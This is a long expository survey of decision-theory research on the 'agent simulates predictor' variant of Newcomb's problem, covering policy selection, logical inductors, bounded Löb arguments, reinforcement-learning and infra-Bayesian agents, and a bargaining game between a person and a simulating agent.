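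Jessica Taylor suggested that ASP looks fair if the agent plays it many times against a predictor that learns from the agent's record, because such a predictor responds to the agent's policy rather than its code. But this changes the problem, because the predictor in Drescher's version has to forecast a single choice by reasoning about the agent's method.

Dai also doubted that anyone needs a definition of fairness that excludes ASP, because he saw no reason to think ASP is unsolvable. Leong suspected that an agent could do well at ASP only by doing badly at other problems. Dai replied that an agent could combine two decision theories, one that does well at problems like ASP and badly at the rest, and one that does the reverse. The agent would first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. This procedure is itself a decision theory, and it does well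 at both kinds of problem. By then Leong had drafted an essay that described a similar procedure and counted some rewards for an agent's inner workings as fair.

The first stage of Dai's procedure also takes time. If the predictor can follow a million steps and the agent spends two million working out that it should decide quickly, the box is already empty. The predictor must be able to follow both this stage and the choice after it, so the agent would have to recognise a problem like ASP by some quick test, before it starts the kind of thinking that would reveal the forecast.

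## 2016 to 2018: choosing a policy early and thinking afterwards

An agent that decides early, as Nesov proposed in 2012, leaves most of its computing power unused. It could instead decide early how it will respond to whatever it computes later, and then simulate the predictor.

### Committing before the simulation is complete

In 2016 Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for ASP that commits to a choice partway through its thinking. Mennen's agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted, and uses them to estimate its winnings conditional on each act. Based on these estimates, it can commit to one-boxing before it has finished simulating the predictor. The predictor can run the agent until it commits, and then prove that the agent will one-box whatever it computes afterwards.

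The estimates could go wrong if the predictor reasons from stronger axioms than the agent does. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will one-box and that the predictor has proved this. If the agent then considers two-boxing, it may conclude that the predictor has proved something false and therefore has inconsistent axioms. In that imagined case the box is still full, and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this mistake, and suspected that it would behave well only if the agent didn't trust itself too much. Such distrust would be a serious handicap in problems where the agent has to rely on its own later choices.

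Drescher responded with two variants of ASP in which the agent has to simulate the predictor. In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it prints a full and correct simulation of the predictor before it names its choice. Each possible output is a long simulation followed by "one box" or "two boxes". An agent that compares complete outputs can't show that any of them pays more than zero until it knows which simulation is correct, and by then it knows the forecast.

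Mennen proposed letting the agent split its output into parts and choose them separately. It could settle on "one box" while the predictor could still follow its reasoning, and work out the simulation afterwards. The algorithm would need a rule for finding useful ways to split an output and deciding how much computing to use on each. The agent would also have to be confident that it would later print the correct simulation. Mennen suggested leaving that job to a simple subroutine, because the agent could predict one more easily than it could predict itself.

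In the second variant, the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem. The agent knows only that decrypting the description will reveal the rules, so it has to compute the forecast before it learns that there are boxes to choose between. Mennen had no good answer. Another contributor suggested that the agent could use the simulation to read the rules, then disregard the forecast when choosing. The predictor couldn't reproduce the agent's simulation of the predictor, but it could assume that the agent had done this correctly and run the agent only on the decrypted problem. But Drescher had asked what general principle would lead an agent to disregard something it had already worked out, and this suggestion doesn't supply one.

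### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

To choose well at an early stage, an agent needs sensible estimates of what long calculations will show. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that provides such estimates in the long run. It distinguishes uncertainty that thinking can't resolve, such as how an unseen coin landed, from uncertainty that thinking can resolve, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Standard probability theory deals only with the first kind. It requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be just as certain of every true statement about the digits of π.

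Their algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. By definition, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits. If a fast program could find a pattern in which statements are true, traders would exploit it until the prices reflected it. For large n, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that the nth digit of π is a 7, unless there is a quick way to do better. It can also learn to forecast a program's output long before it could finish running the program.

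Another result matters for ASP. An inductor that starts from PA becomes confident that a stronger system such as ZFC, if consistent, contains no proof of a contradiction up to any specified length, although it can't prove this in general.

The other result concerns statements about the inductor's own probabilities, such as one that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80 percent on day n. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy; if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no fast strategy can predict which side it will be on, and the statement looks 80 percent likely to be true. An agent can use such statements in place of coin tosses.

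### What an agent learns from unpredictable acts

Conditional estimates are unreliable for acts the agent is certain not to perform. The usual remedy is exploration, or trying an act at random on a small fraction of occasions, but in Newcomb's problem this gives the agent misleading evidence.

Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 times the probability it assigns to the agent one-boxing in the opaque box. The agent departs from its usual act 1 percent of the time, and the predictor can't tell when.

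| Agent's usual act | Opaque box holds | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-box | $10,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both rows, so the agent learns to two-box and ends up in the second row. When it experiments with departing from its usual act, the predictor doesn't foresee the departure, so the agent never learns what would happen if the predictor did.

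*Predictable Exploration* suggests exploring in a way that others can foresee. A simple published schedule wouldn't work, because the agent could use it to predict its own act, which would again make its estimate for the other act unreliable. But if an inductor has run for only a short time, a predictor that has run for longer can foresee its exploration even though the inductor itself can't. Because a short run leaves the agent poorly informed, the early stage chooses a policy instead of an act, and the policy can use what the inductor learns later.

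One commenter on the proposal compared choosing a policy early with the diagonal step and ordinary exploration, which both break as many connections as possible between the agent's choice and other people's forecasts of it. Some of those connections are useful, such as a short argument that lets a partner foresee what the agent will do. An agent that chooses its policy early can keep the useful connections and break the harmful ones. It can also postpone part of the decision, whereas an agent that decides late can't move its decision earlier.

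### How policy selection works

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this idea into a procedure for an agent with n steps of computing:

1. Run a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is far smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n).
2. Take a set of policies, each of which is a program that receives the inductor's state after n steps and returns an act.
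3. Use the inductor's probabilities after f(n) steps to estimate the winnings from each policy, and pick the best. On rare occasions, pick a policy at random instead.
4. Run the inductor for the full n steps.
5. Give the result to the chosen policy and perform the act it returns.

If n is 1,500,000 and the logarithm is to base 2, the agent picks its policy after about 20 steps and has nearly all of its computing power left.

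After such a short run, the inductor may not have assigned a probability to any statement that mentions n. Slepnev ran into a similar difficulty in the limited predictor problem, when the limit was too long to write out in a short proof. Demski avoids the inductor's difficulty by judging each policy on all problems with the same value of f(n). In the example, with f(n) rounded down, these are the problems with n from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy can still use the exact value of n later.

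The set of policies has to grow slowly as n increases. If it contained many policies with inaccurate estimates, the one with the highest estimate would probably be overrated. If the set grew slowly enough, traders could profit by betting against all the policies near the top, which would correct the estimates. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work, but didn't calculate one.

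For ASP, Demski gives the predictor g(n) steps, which is more than f(n) but less than n. Consider two of the agent's policies:

- One-box, whatever the later state shows.
- Perform the act with the highest expected winnings according to the later state.

After f(n) steps, the agent doesn't yet know what is in the box. If its early estimates are sensible, they account for the predictor's ability to repeat those f(n) steps and find out which policy the agent picked. The first policy is then worth about $1,000,000. The second is worth about $1,000 because, by Drescher's argument, an agent that followed it would two-box. So the agent picks the first policy, and the predictor fills the box. The agent can then simulate the predictor in full, and it one-boxes knowing the million is there.

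The predictor can also repeat the rare random choices in the third step, so it fills the box when the agent is about to try a one-boxing policy and leaves it empty before a two-boxing one. These experiments give the agent the comparison missing from the table.

In LaVictoire's version of ASP, the predictor has stronger axioms and the agent has more computing power. Demski needs only the difference in computing power, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms.

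Paul Christiano asked how the procedure differed from a later version of updateless decision theory. Demski answered that policy selection is precisely defined and makes the agent mostly, not totally, updateless, with f determining the degree. Policy selection could also help with Drescher's encrypted problem. A policy can include an instruction such as "if the rules turn out to be Newcomb's, one-box whatever the key has revealed", which gives the agent a reason to disregard the forecast. This would work only if the agent, at the early stage, took seriously the possibility of facing Newcomb's rules before it had read them.

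### A predictor that acts on its confidence

Demski's predictor doesn't have to be right every time. If the agent settles on one act, the predictor eventually forecasts that act reliably, but on a given occasion it can base its prediction only on a probability. How often the agent should one-box depends on how the predictor uses this probability.

Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 percent likely to one-box. As with the earlier cutoff of one half, the agent does best to one-box only slightly more often than the cutoff requires. An agent that one-boxes 96 percent of the time gets $1,000,040 on average if the predictor estimates that probability correctly.

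At best, this strategy earns $50 more than always one-boxing. It isn't worth the risk if getting so close to the cutoff raises the chance that the predictor's estimate will fall below 95 percent by more than about 1 in 20,000. The agent has to judge that risk when it picks its policy, before it can run the predictor and see the estimate.

If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent should one-box every time. As in Aaronson's example of randomizing, each percentage point of probability of two-boxing costs the agent $10,000 and brings in $10.

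### Why a search for proofs cannot do the same

Slepnev's agents searched for proofs instead of assigning probabilities. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* explained why it probably wouldn't work for such agents to use a short search to choose a policy and a longer one to carry it out.

In the commenter's example, the predictor reasons from PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. It spends T1 steps looking for a proof that the agent will one-box, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent reasons from PA alone and has T2 steps available, far more than T1. Suppose the agent uses only T0 steps, far fewer than T1 but enough to find some useful proofs. For example, T0 might be 1,000, T1 a million and T2 a trillion.

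The agent can then reason that if it one-boxes now, there will be a short proof that it does, and the predictor will find that proof and fill the box. The agent doesn't need to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound, because the box will be full as long as the predictor finds the proof. In so short a time the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

An agent that always stopped at T0 would do badly at problems that reward longer thought. It needs a way to tell when stopping is best. In ASP, it would have to prove that stopping now pays $1,000,000 and that thinking for longer pays at most $1,000. It could do this only at a point that meets two conditions:

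- It is early enough for the agent to prove that if it acted now, the predictor could still prove what it did.
- It is late enough for the agent to verify that the predictor won't prove anything false in the time it has. Until then, the agent can't rule out getting $1,001,000 by waiting and taking both boxes.

The second condition is hard to meet because of Löb's theorem. Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Any axioms that could prove "if these axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. A sound system can therefore prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway.

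Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a claim about a number k. Suppose a system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof shorter than some limit, where the limit grows fast enough with k. The system can then prove p(k) itself for every k beyond a certain point. So considering only short proofs doesn't give the agent a quick general argument for trusting proofs. The agent could still check a particular predictor by going through that predictor's whole search, but this takes at least as long as the search does, and by then the agent has been thinking for too long for the predictor to prove what it will do.

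The commenter thought it very unlikely that any point would be both early enough and late enough, but did not prove this. A logical inductor has better prospects because it can learn to trust stronger axioms without proving them sound. It may therefore trust the predictor's forecasts for some time before it can compute them, and it can choose its policy during that period.

### How early is early enough?

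Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it depends on choosing f carefully but includes no method for doing so. The agent has to pick its policy after its probabilities have become sensible but before it can infer the forecast from them.

If f(n) is too small, the early probabilities may be very unreliable. A logical inductor's good properties hold in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they may take a very long time to emerge. They also show that you could set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and it would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about a policy chosen on that day. In Demski's example of f(n) = log(n), with logarithms to base 2, n has to reach about 10^301 before the early stage gets 1,000 steps.

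If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows what is in the box when it compares policies. Two-boxing then looks $1,000 better, as in Drescher's original problem. The limit depends on the predictor. An early stage of 10,000 steps might work against a predictor with a million steps, but a predictor with 1,000 steps couldn't simulate it.

A slower-growing f lets the agent cooperate with weaker predictors, but the agent has to choose its policy knowing less. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off and described it for a related problem, counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin. If the agent can work out the digit in f(n) steps, it won't adopt a policy of paying. To pay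 even when the digit is easy to compute, it must choose its policy while it still takes seriously some possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could check for problems like ASP at the start and decide immediately if it finds one. That check would be the quick test that Dai's combined procedure needs. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise such problems or decide how to act on them.

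Richard Ngo proposed adding an even earlier stage, which would run for f(f(n)) steps and decide how to use the stage at f(n). With base 2 logarithms and n = 10^301, the first stage would run for about 10 steps. Martín Soto objected that more stages give more protection against learning things too soon, but also give more power to a stage with very little knowledge. He argued that no general solution is possible, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information, and so learned it, or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Soto accepted that some choices of f might still work well for the problems that agents actually meet.

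Choosing a policy at an early stage doesn't help if the agent has the crucial information from the start. In another of Demski's examples, someone creates an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. This is like ASP, with the agent's existence in place of the million. If the agent can choose a policy before it works out whether it exists, it will choose to plant flowers. But if its starting axioms describe the agent, it may infer that it exists before it has chosen anything, and then see no reason to plant them.

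Demski also gave an example that no growing f seems to solve. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses because of exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Suppose the early stage had a proof that crossing yields nothing. It would pick a policy of staying put, so the agent would cross only when exploring, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would in fact yield nothing. Since a proof that crossing yields nothing would make that conclusion true, the agent can prove it by Löb's theorem, and it stops crossing except when it explores. A slower f delays this proof but doesn't prevent it. Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth favoured crossing. Demski expected that trader to be ruined once the inductor began proving that crossing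 was bad, but agreed that the argument needed more checking.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski also considered what an agent means when it asks what would happen if it one-boxed. In ASP, an early stage associates one-boxing with a full box, while a late stage treats the contents as fixed. Demski thought that neither answer was uniquely correct, although some stages come closer than others to what people intuitively mean by the question. On this view, there is no need to find a single correct account of how the forecast depends on the choice, which readers had disputed in 2010. But it doesn't explain why the agent should act on the early answer once it has the late one. The procedure locks the policy in, and Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choice.

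### Nisan's attempt to keep the later knowledge

In 2018 Nisan, another contributor to these discussions, tried a different way of combining early and late beliefs in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*. Nisan's agent evaluates acts rather than choosing a policy. It estimates its winnings from each act using its late beliefs, unless those beliefs make the act very improbable, in which case it uses an estimate from an early stage k. Suppose the predictor pays in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, and the agent expects to one-box. Using its late beliefs, the agent values one-boxing at about $1,000,000. It considers two-boxing very improbable, so it uses the stage-k estimate for that act. At stage k it expects the predictor to foresee the choice, so it values two-boxing at only about $1,000 and therefore one-boxes.

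The early estimate leaves out useful things the agent has learned since. Nisan added a $1,000,000 bonus for two-boxing on about half of all occasions, which the agent can identify but the predictor can't. The agent should two-box only when there is a bonus. The predictor then gives one-boxing a probability of one half, so one-boxing pays $500,000. When there is no bonus, the agent knows this, but the early estimate doesn't take it into account. It values two-boxing at $1,000 plus half of the bonus, or $501,000, so two-boxing looks better even though the agent should one-box.

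Nisan's remedy was to give the early estimate as much of the later knowledge as possible without revealing which act the agent will choose. This resembles differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual's data. Nisan stated a theorem that such an agent could, in the long run, do at least as well as any agent that always performs the same act.

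Nisan later added a warning that the article had major flaws. The theorem and the examples work only with a different measure of how much later knowledge the estimate keeps. The result also depends heavily on which facts go into the construction, and including many of them isn't enough. Even if the theorem had held as stated, someone would still have had to give the agent a k small enough for the weakest predictor in the problem to follow.

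## From 2019: whether experience teaches an agent to stay predictable

Policy selection works only if someone has chosen how early the agent should pick its policy. An agent that meets the predictor many times might learn the timing itself, by finding out which ways of choosing earn it more money.

Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, argued that knowing the right answers to toy problems is only a start, because no formal theory yet gives all of them. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, objected that decision theorists give the agent a description of the world and ask what it should do, whereas a real agent has to learn that description, including the claim that the predictor is reliable. Demski agreed that learning and decision-making should be treated together, but they disagreed about what an agent would learn in "agent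 simulates predictor" (ASP).

### Learning from repeated play

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Kosoy expected any such agent to end up one-boxing if it played Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because one-boxing earns more money. The agent learns from experience what causes what, so it would come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. It would therefore one-box even though it looks like a follower of causal decision theory (CDT), since it treats its own acts as having no earlier cause.

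Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent, and worried that the agent might never settle on one choice. While it two-boxed, it would be attracted to the idea that one-boxing would fill the box. Once it one-boxed, it would be tempted to two-box by the idea that the box stays full whatever it does.

Kosoy answered that it depends on what the predictor bases its predictions on. A weak predictor that learns from past choices is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough leads the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will learn to two-box. Kosoy doubted that this case was a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single instruction to defect, with a note in the code that it defects only because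 it knows the other player will. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

### What a full box next time is worth

An agent that one-boxes to influence later forecasts gives up $1,000 now for a larger sum later. Let d be its discount factor, the value it places today on a dollar received one round from now. If d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents to the agent today.

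Suppose there are two rounds. In the first, the predictor has no record of the agent's choices, so the opaque box holds some amount X that doesn't depend on the agent. In the second, the predictor forecasts that the agent will repeat its first-round choice. The agent takes both boxes in the second round because there is no third.

| First choice | Winnings in round 1 | Winnings in round 2 | Total value in round 1 |
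|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | X | $1,001,000 | X + d × 1,001,000 |
| Two-box | X + 1,000 | $1,000 | X + 1,000 + d × 1,000 |

One-boxing first is better if d is above 0.001, because d × $1,000,000 is then more than $1,000. At d = 0.9, the agent gives up $1,000 for something it values at $900,000. At d = 0.0005, the later million is worth only $500 to it, so it should take both boxes. A less reliable predictor raises the cutoff. If the second forecast matches the first choice only 51 percent of the time, one-boxing adds $20,000 to the agent's expected winnings in round 2, and d has to be above 0.05.

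Demski described an agent whose meetings with the predictor are so far apart that the immediate $1,000 outweighs everything one-boxing would bring later. Kosoy replied that this agent *should* two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would take both boxes today and commit to one-boxing next time. Demski thought something had still gone wrong, because in every round the agent would take both boxes while wishing it were the kind of agent that predictably takes one.

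The agent's choice in the last round is harder to explain by impatience, because it is the same at d = 1. In the table, the agent takes both boxes in round 2 and gets $1,001,000, but only because the predictor naively copies the first choice. A predictor that knew the game was ending would foresee the two-boxing and leave the second box empty whatever the agent had done before. One-boxing in the first round would then gain nothing, so the agent would two-box there as well. In a 100-round game, the same reasoning applies to every round, from the last back to the first. The agent two-boxes each time and collects $100,000 in total, whereas an agent that predictably one-boxed would collect $100 million.

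Demski pointed out this unwinding, and also that an agent might reasonably expect never to face another problem of this kind. The backward argument can't start if nobody knows which round is the last. If every round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, that chance acts like a discount factor of 0.9, and one-boxing is still worthwhile against the predictor that copies the last choice.

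### A predictor that is right the first time

Demski then removed the earlier rounds. In this version, the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they meet. The predictor is much slower than the agent, but it can learn from similar, simpler problems to forecast correctly in the first round. An agent that was going to one-box would find the million immediately. Its reason for one-boxing couldn't be the effect on later rounds, and steep discounting wouldn't justify taking both boxes.

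Kosoy objected that an agent so much more powerful than the predictor could compute the prediction and do the opposite, so nobody can simply assume the predictor is right. Demski answered that the agent *could* do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Unlike Scriven's contrapredictive chooser, the agent gains nothing just from surprising the predictor.

Kosoy also objected that the agent must have learned somehow that the predictor would be right the first time. Perhaps it had met many predictors, one after another. In that case it would already have learned a model in which one-boxing causes predictors to fill the box.

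Demski answered that, as in policy selection, the agent could commit to one-boxing while the slow predictor could still follow its thinking. To learn when to commit early, the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems chosen at random. It would try only to get the best score in each one, but it could discover that being predictable sometimes helps. If it discovered this too late, it could probably do no better than take both boxes.

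Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a learner that could do it. The sketch uses her idea of Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent is connected to a computer and chooses which programs to run. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. The predictor succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for it to follow, in which case the predictor might, for example, assume the worst. Kosoy set this up as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it applies directly to Newcomb's problem.

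The agent doesn't need a complete theory of its surroundings. It can use incomplete hypotheses, which describe only some regularities, and judge each by the winnings it guarantees:

- "If I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full" guarantees $1,000,000.
- A hypothesis that states exactly how the forecast depends on the agent's state guarantees only $1,000, because it doesn't say what that state will be.

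The agent therefore comes to act on the first. It may know everything about how the predictor works and still one-box, as long as it can't exploit the predictor to get even more.

Of the proposals so far, this comes closest to an agent that *learns* to refuse to simulate. But it is a sketch without a proof, and it needs many rounds. The agent's initial beliefs must also allow that running a program can affect the outside world, since otherwise it would never consider that a calculation might cost it the million. Kosoy noted that such beliefs have a drawback and that it might be best to favour hypotheses with few side effects.

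Demski returned to the subject of learning in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which argues that updateless decision theory (UDT) assumes the agent knows what problem it faces but gives it no dependable way to find out. A UDT agent picks its policy using its initial beliefs. Suppose it initially believes it has a 50 percent chance of landing in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to respond to new information in the ordinary way. The agent would keep sacrificing money on Earth to please the lizards, even after a lifetime without meeting one. Demski considered letting the agent absorb each fact after a delay. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, such an agent might learn from earlier rounds that the predictor is reliable while still choosing its policy without using the latest prediction.

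### When experience teaches two-boxing

Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box holds only for some predictors. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study predictors that know the agent's policy (the probability that it takes each act) but not which act it will take this time. They compare this to a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, so careful driving looks safe and adds little time to its journeys. If the car then drives carefully every day, people learn that they can cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer than they did on careful days during the test.

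In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box always holds 5. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. As with the agent that explored unpredictably, two-boxing looks better (here by 5) whatever the agent usually does. So if the learner settles on a policy, it always two-boxes and gets 5, when it would have got 10 by always one-boxing.

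This result applies to agents that estimate the value of each act, keep trying every act indefinitely, and eventually choose the one with the higher estimate nearly all the time. An agent that stops experimenting early can go on one-boxing, because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more against the same forecast. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The agent then earns more in rounds where it one-boxes, as Kosoy said. She also remarked in the thread that an agent would find it hard to learn from experience that a predictor responds to the agent's own probabilities.

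### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set out what a learning agent with limited computing power should be required to do. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a stock of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

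- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can satisfy both by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. A small regular allowance ensures that even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another test.

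Suppose that a perfect predictor forecasts the agent's act in every round. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" is then right whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always at least $1,000,000. Since the agent mustn't overestimate, its winnings must average at least that much. Two-boxing pays only $1,000 against this predictor, so the agent must one-box in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues draw this conclusion, and say that their agents generally act as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in problems of this kind.

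These agents care only about the current round, so they don't one-box to influence the next forecast. The discount factor makes no difference, and neither does knowing which round is last. But the theory's guarantee of good behaviour holds only in the long run, so it doesn't cover the first-round problem that worried Demski.

The same theorem leads to two-boxing if one of the hypotheses can compute the forecast in time, as in ASP. That hypothesis can run the predictor, recommend taking both boxes and promise exactly what they contain. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent's long-run average reward must be at least the average total in the two boxes. Each round of one-boxing leaves $1,000 behind, so the agent has to two-box nearly always, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. The theory judges hypotheses by whether they deliver what they promise, so it can't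 penalise one for using a calculation that led the predictor to leave the box empty.

In the 2019 thread, Demski had hoped that a suitable definition of regret would lead a learner to one-box. Regret usually measures how much more the agent would have won with the best act, given what was in the boxes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which minimising this regret would mean choosing the policy that wins least. If the agent one-boxes with probability r, one-boxing pays 0.25 + 0.5r and two-boxing pays 0.25r more. Always one-boxing therefore wins 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always two-boxing wins 0.25 with no regret. Demski wanted the agent to compare itself with a one-boxing *strategy*, which would have had a fuller box.

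### An agent that compares policies

Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses became part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents that can't describe their whole world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that it "basically solves" Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a range of possible environments without assigning a probability to each, and choose the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of them. If one slot machine pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and another between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent plays the second because its worst-case probability is higher.

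In May 2026, researchers reported the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tried it on Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $10 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $11 | $1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is to one-box with some probability r. If its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

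(1 − α) + r × (2α − 1).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5, the forecast is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the policy. The agent's expected reward works out as

11 − 10α + r × (20α − 11).

The last bracket is zero at α = 0.55. Above that accuracy, the reward rises with r, so the agent should always one-box. Below it, the agent should always two-box.

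| Accuracy α | Reward for always one-boxing | Reward for always two-boxing | Best one-boxing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 | 0% |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | Any |
| 0.60 | $6.00 | $5.00 | 100% |
| 0.90 | $9.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100% |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward.

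The threshold is 0.55 instead of the usual 0.5005 because the visible dollar is a tenth of the prize, while Newcomb's $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. In general, one-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5 + (visible sum)/(2 × prize), which is 0.5 + 1/20 here and 0.5 + 1,000/2,000,000 in the original problem.

Against a perfect version of this predictor, the learners that Bell and colleagues studied would gradually shift toward two-boxing and a reward of $1. The infra-Bayesian agent gets $10 because it compares policies and accounts for how the forecast depends on them.

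But the researchers supplied this knowledge. The agent started with the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn from playing. Because the rules were fully specified, its worst-case reasoning had only one environment to consider, and an agent that simply maximised expected reward over policies would have made the same choice. The result confirms that the program handles a policy-dependent problem correctly, but it provides no evidence that experience would teach an agent to one-box.

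This agent also can't simulate the predictor before picking its one-boxing rate, and the predictor reads the policy directly, however the agent arrived at it. The experiment therefore doesn't test Kosoy's 2019 proposal. A test would need a predictor that gives up on calculations it can't follow, and an agent with a computer that can run the predictor's program. The agent would also need enough rounds to learn that running the program leaves the box empty.

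## From 2011: games in which players can simulate each other

Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to a fixed rule and has no stake in whether the agent leaves with a million dollars. An agent can therefore make itself easy to predict without giving the predictor a way to exploit it. If the predictor is another player who wants a share of the money, being predictable can leave the agent with less.

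### Demanding nine and leaving one

In 2011 Slepnev described a game between a person and an agent that can fully simulate the person. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. If they add up to more, neither gets anything.

Soares and Fallenstein use the game to show that an agent can lose by being the better predictor. Their agent follows the version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that searches for proofs. The person doesn't know the details, but has heard that such agents predict very well. If the person writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any other number would earn the agent nothing. So the person writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

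| Person writes | Agent's best reply | Person gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or $0 | $0 |

Writing 10 would be a gamble, because the agent gets nothing whatever it replies and has no reason to write 0.

Like the weak predictor in Drescher's problem, the person can't simulate the agent but can foresee how it will respond to something it has computed. Drescher's predictor gains nothing from this, while the person gains $4 over an equal split. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's ignorance to a "first mover advantage". The person doesn't have to write first to have this advantage, because the agent's number depends on the person's, which the person chooses without simulating the agent.

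Refusing to simulate the person could help the agent if the person foresees the refusal. A person who expects the agent to write 5 without simulating them does best by writing 5 too. But if the person has already written 9, an agent that refuses and writes 5 gets nothing instead of $1. An agent that simulates the person but always writes 5 would do just as well as one that refuses, as long as the person can foresee that rule.

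One reader thought that UDT should already avoid the trap, because an agent that compares policies wouldn't choose a policy of writing 1 when it predicts a 9. The reply was that people do want a theory that works this way, but the version of UDT that searches for proofs doesn't, and the hard part is writing an algorithm that does.

Choosing a policy early, as Demski proposed for Drescher's problem, doesn't provide one here. If the person can foresee the agent's policy and will make the best reply, the agent's most profitable policy is to write 9 whatever happens. The person can reason in the same way, so each player wants to be the one who commits. In Drescher's problem, the predictor has no reason to commit to anything first, because it doesn't mind if the agent commits to one-boxing.

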